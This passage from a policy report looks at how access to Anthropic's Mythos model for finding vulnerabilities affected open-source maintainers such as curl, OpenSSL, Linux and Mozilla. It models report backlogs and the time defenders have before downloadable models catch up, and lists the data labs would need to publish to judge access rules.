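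Nobody has published an installation rate for any of these fixes, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a patch may not be widely installed. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge certificates and so pass off a fake website as a bank's. The library's developers fixed it, but each device stays exposed until its manufacturer builds an update with the new version and the owner installs it. wolfSSL published eight CVE records with one release in late 2025, 15 with a release in early 2026 and 22 with the next, so manufacturers also have more fixes to keep up with.

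### What maintainers experienced

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by the autumn of 2026. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, its executive director counted a little over 400 reports in 12 months, of which 43 led to a published CVE. The other nine in ten still took an expert's time, and it is often harder to prove that a bug can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

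Extra staff helped OpenSSL but did not clear its backlog. The project used public money from Germany to hire two engineers to work through its open issues, which include ordinary bugs and feature requests as well as security flaws. They and their colleagues dealt with 1,188 issues in a year. According to Arab48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026), which draws on a report by Axios, new issues still outnumbered closed ones in most of the recent months the project reviewed.

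By the spring of 2026, the Linux kernel's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier, according to kernel developer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Tarreau also said the list was getting duplicate reports every day, with different people reporting the same bug, which had not happened before.

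Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that these duplicates had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Reporters couldn't see what others had already sent, so maintainers spent their time pointing people to fixes from weeks before. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the project now treats flaws found with AI as public and wants reporters to send them straight to the relevant maintainer, with a tested way to reproduce them. Torvalds also asked people to write a patch. A lab that approves ten finders to search the same code may therefore gain little more than it would from one.

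curl, the data transfer tool, has been through several stages. Early in 2026 it stopped paying for reports because so many were invented by AI. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reported in April that the worthless reports had gone and that good ones had replaced them in numbers the team could barely handle. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, then closed the project to vulnerability reports for the whole of July. He called it the "summer of bliss" in a post collected under Stenberg, in *QUERY with curl*. Customers with paid support contracts still got help. Everyone else had to wait until 3 August, including anyone who had found a serious flaw with a restricted model.

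The pressure continued after the break. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl team brought a release forward in mid-October because of one significant flaw and fixed 21 others with it. The following week, about ten new reports arrived each day, and the team decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from 26 October. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to use those flaws, but he hoped more people would help assess them.

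### Mythos and curl

curl is also the best-documented case of a maintainer who was promised Mythos and didn't get it. The Linux Foundation was handing out access for open-source projects through Alpha-Omega, which offered Stenberg the model. He signed the contract, and then weeks passed. Alpha-Omega's representatives told him that a hiccup had delayed his access and eventually offered to have someone else run the scan and send him the results.

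In his 11 May post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he happily accepted. The distinction didn't matter much to him because he would have had little time to try different prompts.

He received the report on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any mistakes, and the team began fixing those it agreed with.

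Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the tools curl already used. Those tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had the easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other projects. He also thought that AI tools were far better than older code analysers, and that any project that hadn't used one would probably find a huge number of flaws by doing so.

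Being denied direct access seems to have harmed curl very little. Stenberg got the findings, and his team could judge them without the model. A lone volunteer might have needed much longer to reject the three false alarms. The case is also weak evidence about a project that no AI tool has scanned before, where the first scan may matter more than which model runs it.

curl's later experience with Anthropic's OSS-Scanner points the same way. This free service scans open-source projects that ask to join, and a curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October. On 5 November Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

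| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a patch that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. A lab could call the same batch 91% or 11% accurate, depending on whether it counted all real problems or only vulnerabilities. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether to stay in the scheme if the findings remained so trivial.

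### Mozilla's direct access

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, itself used an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found through that work. Two versions earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs that it found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, according to a company post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (*Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, TechRepublic, 2026).

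Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos is the strongest public example of direct access leading to fixes. Mozilla found the flaws, repaired them and shipped the repairs to users within weeks. It is less clear how much danger the fixes removed. VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* notes that Mozilla's security advisory groups some of the bugs together, so it doesn't list 271 separate CVE entries.

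Firefox's 271 fixes with direct access, compared with curl's one vulnerability without it, don't show that direct access made the difference, because the two projects differed in almost every other way too. Firefox is a much larger program, so it has more code that could contain flaws. Several AI tools had already been used to check curl for months. Mozilla has paid security staff, who built their own testing system around the model, while curl got a single scan. The two teams also use different criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, and curl's had become stricter.

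The increase from 22 to 271 at Mozilla is a better comparison because both figures come from the same program and the same company. But the model was not the only thing that changed. Mozilla's staff had gained two months of practice, and they may have spent more time and computing power on the second search.

### More finders or better-equipped maintainers

A hypothetical project shows how the two kinds of access affect a queue of reports. It receives 70 reports a month, as OpenSSL does at its busiest. Its maintainers have 100 hours a month for security and need five hours per report, so they can deal with 20 and the other 50 join the backlog. If better tools or more people raised their capacity to 60 reports a month, the backlog would grow by only 10 a month.

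Suppose a lab admits more finders, who send the project another 30 reports a month. The table also includes a case where someone removes duplicates first. Akrites estimates that about 30% of reports are duplicates, so this removes 21 of the original 70.

| Change | Reports a month | Capacity | Monthly change in backlog | Backlog after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | +50 | 300 |
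| More finders | 100 | 20 | +80 | 480 |
| Better-equipped maintainers | 70 | 60 | +10 | 60 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | +40 | 240 |
| Better-equipped maintainers, duplicates removed | 49 | 60 | −11 | None |

If one report in ten is a real vulnerability, as at OpenSSL, and the maintainers take reports in the order they arrive, they fix about two vulnerabilities a month at the lower capacity. Adding 30 similar reports doesn't change that number, because the maintainers were already working at full capacity. Tripling their capacity raises the number to about six.

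The case for admitting more finders is much stronger if the new ones are unusually good. If all 30 of their reports describe serious, real flaws, and the maintainers know from experience to read those first, they could fix 20 serious flaws a month instead of two, with no extra capacity. This is a good argument for choosing finders by their track record. It fails if the maintainers can't tell the good reports from the rest, which has become harder now that nearly every report is long, polished and technically plausible.

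Finders can also reduce maintainers' work by supplying fixes. If every report came with a tested patch and took half as long to handle, the maintainers could deal with 40 a month and the backlog would grow by 30. But reports to curl rarely include a fix, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the fix isn't usually the slow part. Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability takes hours or days, and the repair is normally quick after that.

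That is also a problem for the case for equipping maintainers. The example assumes that capacity can triple, but nobody has measured how much a restricted model speeds up a maintainer's judgement. In the same slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context, which is the part that takes longest. When he listed the help curl needed, he asked companies to pay for more developers, not for access to a model. Giving a maintainer the model can also lengthen her queue. When the curl project asked for a scan, it got 45 reports in one morning.

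A more basic objection to judging access by queues is that they leave out flaws nobody has reported, which attackers can still find. A project with 300 unread reports may be no more vulnerable than one that nobody has examined, and its maintainers can at least search the reports for the worst flaws. A queue is a reason to put more effort into confirming and fixing flaws, but it doesn't show that maintainers would be better off knowing less.

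### How long a head start lasts

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. It gives the newest estimate of how long defenders keep their head start, which is six to seven months. Mythos fits this estimate fairly well, since Anthropic's researchers found GLM‑5.3 comparable a little under six months after Mythos was announced.

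Defenders have six or seven months to find the flaws, confirm them, report them, wait for fixes and get the fixes installed. Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November, published almost seven months after the launch, gives a rough idea of how far they got. About 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix, and most of the findings on its list hadn't been reviewed.

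Mozilla used the time far better, releasing its fixes two weeks after the launch. A head start is therefore worth more to an organisation that can release fixes quickly, which is another reason to give some weight to capacity to fix when choosing who gets a model first. Partners that sell or run their own software may have done as well as Mozilla, but outsiders cannot tell without their fix rates.

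The head start is also shorter for flaws that other tools can find. AISLE, a security company that uses AI, reported a flaw in OpenSSL on 6 January 2026 and wrote the fix. An Anthropic researcher reported the same flaw 63 days later, probably with Mythos, according to AISLE. The company has a product to sell, but it says that OpenSSL's advisory records both reports. OpenSSL also credits a Red Hat engineer and the same Anthropic researcher with finding another flaw. If defenders with different tools keep finding the same flaws, some attackers are probably finding them too.

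Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, shares LWN editor Jonathan Corbet's doubt that secrecy still helps much. But Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, adds that attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones. If so, restricting access to a model that is good at this, or at proving that an exploit works, would still slow attackers down, even when searching for flaws takes little effort.

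Once a fix is public, defenders have much less than six months before attackers exploit the flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw after its fix came out, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Those figures predate models that could build exploits reliably, so the delay may well be shorter now.

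If a hospital installs fixes after 30 days and attackers need five days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. If restricted access delays the exploit until day 20, the exposure falls to 10 days. Installing fixes within 10 days would leave the hospital exposed for only five days, even without restricted access. Restricted access also stops helping once attackers get a comparable model, but the hospital would still benefit from faster updates.

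Supporters of strict vetting can reply that each new model renews the head start, because it may find flaws that the downloadable ones can't, and defenders get another six or seven months to deal with those. The argument is reasonable as long as the lag lasts. But maintainers also get a new batch of reports with every model, before they have cleared the previous one.

### What labs would have to publish

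None of the existing figures shows the effect of an eligibility rule, because Anthropic doesn't break its results down by the kind of user who produced them. An outsider can't tell whether a volunteer with Defense Access leads to more fixes than a testing firm with Red Team Access. To find out, researchers would need at least these data for each access tier:

| Data | What it would show |
|---|---|
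| Applications, approvals, refusals and abandoned applications, by type of applicant | Whom the rule keeps out |
| Flaws found, confirmed, reported and fixed, by type of user, with dates | Which users' findings lead to repairs, and how quickly |
| Severity as the maintainer rated it | Whether the repairs mattered |
| Share of reports that someone else had already made | How much the programme added |
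| Share of users running the fixed version after 30 and 90 days | Whether the fix reached anyone |
| Suspended accounts and confirmed misuse | What the rule failed to prevent |

Labs already have most of the data for the first and last rows. For the middle rows, they would need users to report back, much as Microsoft requires of its early-warning partners. Software makers would have to supply the installation figures, which is feasible for a browser that checks for updates but very hard for a library that manufacturers copy into their products. A lab could publish all these figures as totals, without naming applicants or describing unfixed flaws.

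Totals alone would still mislead, since approved users differ from refused ones. Projects with access may fix flaws faster only because they have more staff. A lab with more suitable applicants than places could address this by drawing lots to decide who gets access first. The most important projects could get access without entering the draw, and the rest would wait no longer on average than they do now.

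Anthropic is well placed to run such a test because it already sends reports to hundreds of projects. It could pick 200 similar projects, send them all reports of the same quality, and offer half of the maintainers direct access to the model that found the flaws. Suppose each project gets one report, and maintainers fix 45% of the flaws within 90 days with the model and 30% without it. The difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, which is enough to conclude that access probably helps but not to say by how much. A third group could get a few hours of an engineer's time instead, to test whether maintainers need the model as much as they need another person.

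A trial like this can't measure the harm from admitting an attacker, because such cases should be rare and hard to detect. A lab could still publish how many approved accounts it has closed for misuse, what those users did, and whether they could have done the same with a model anyone can download.
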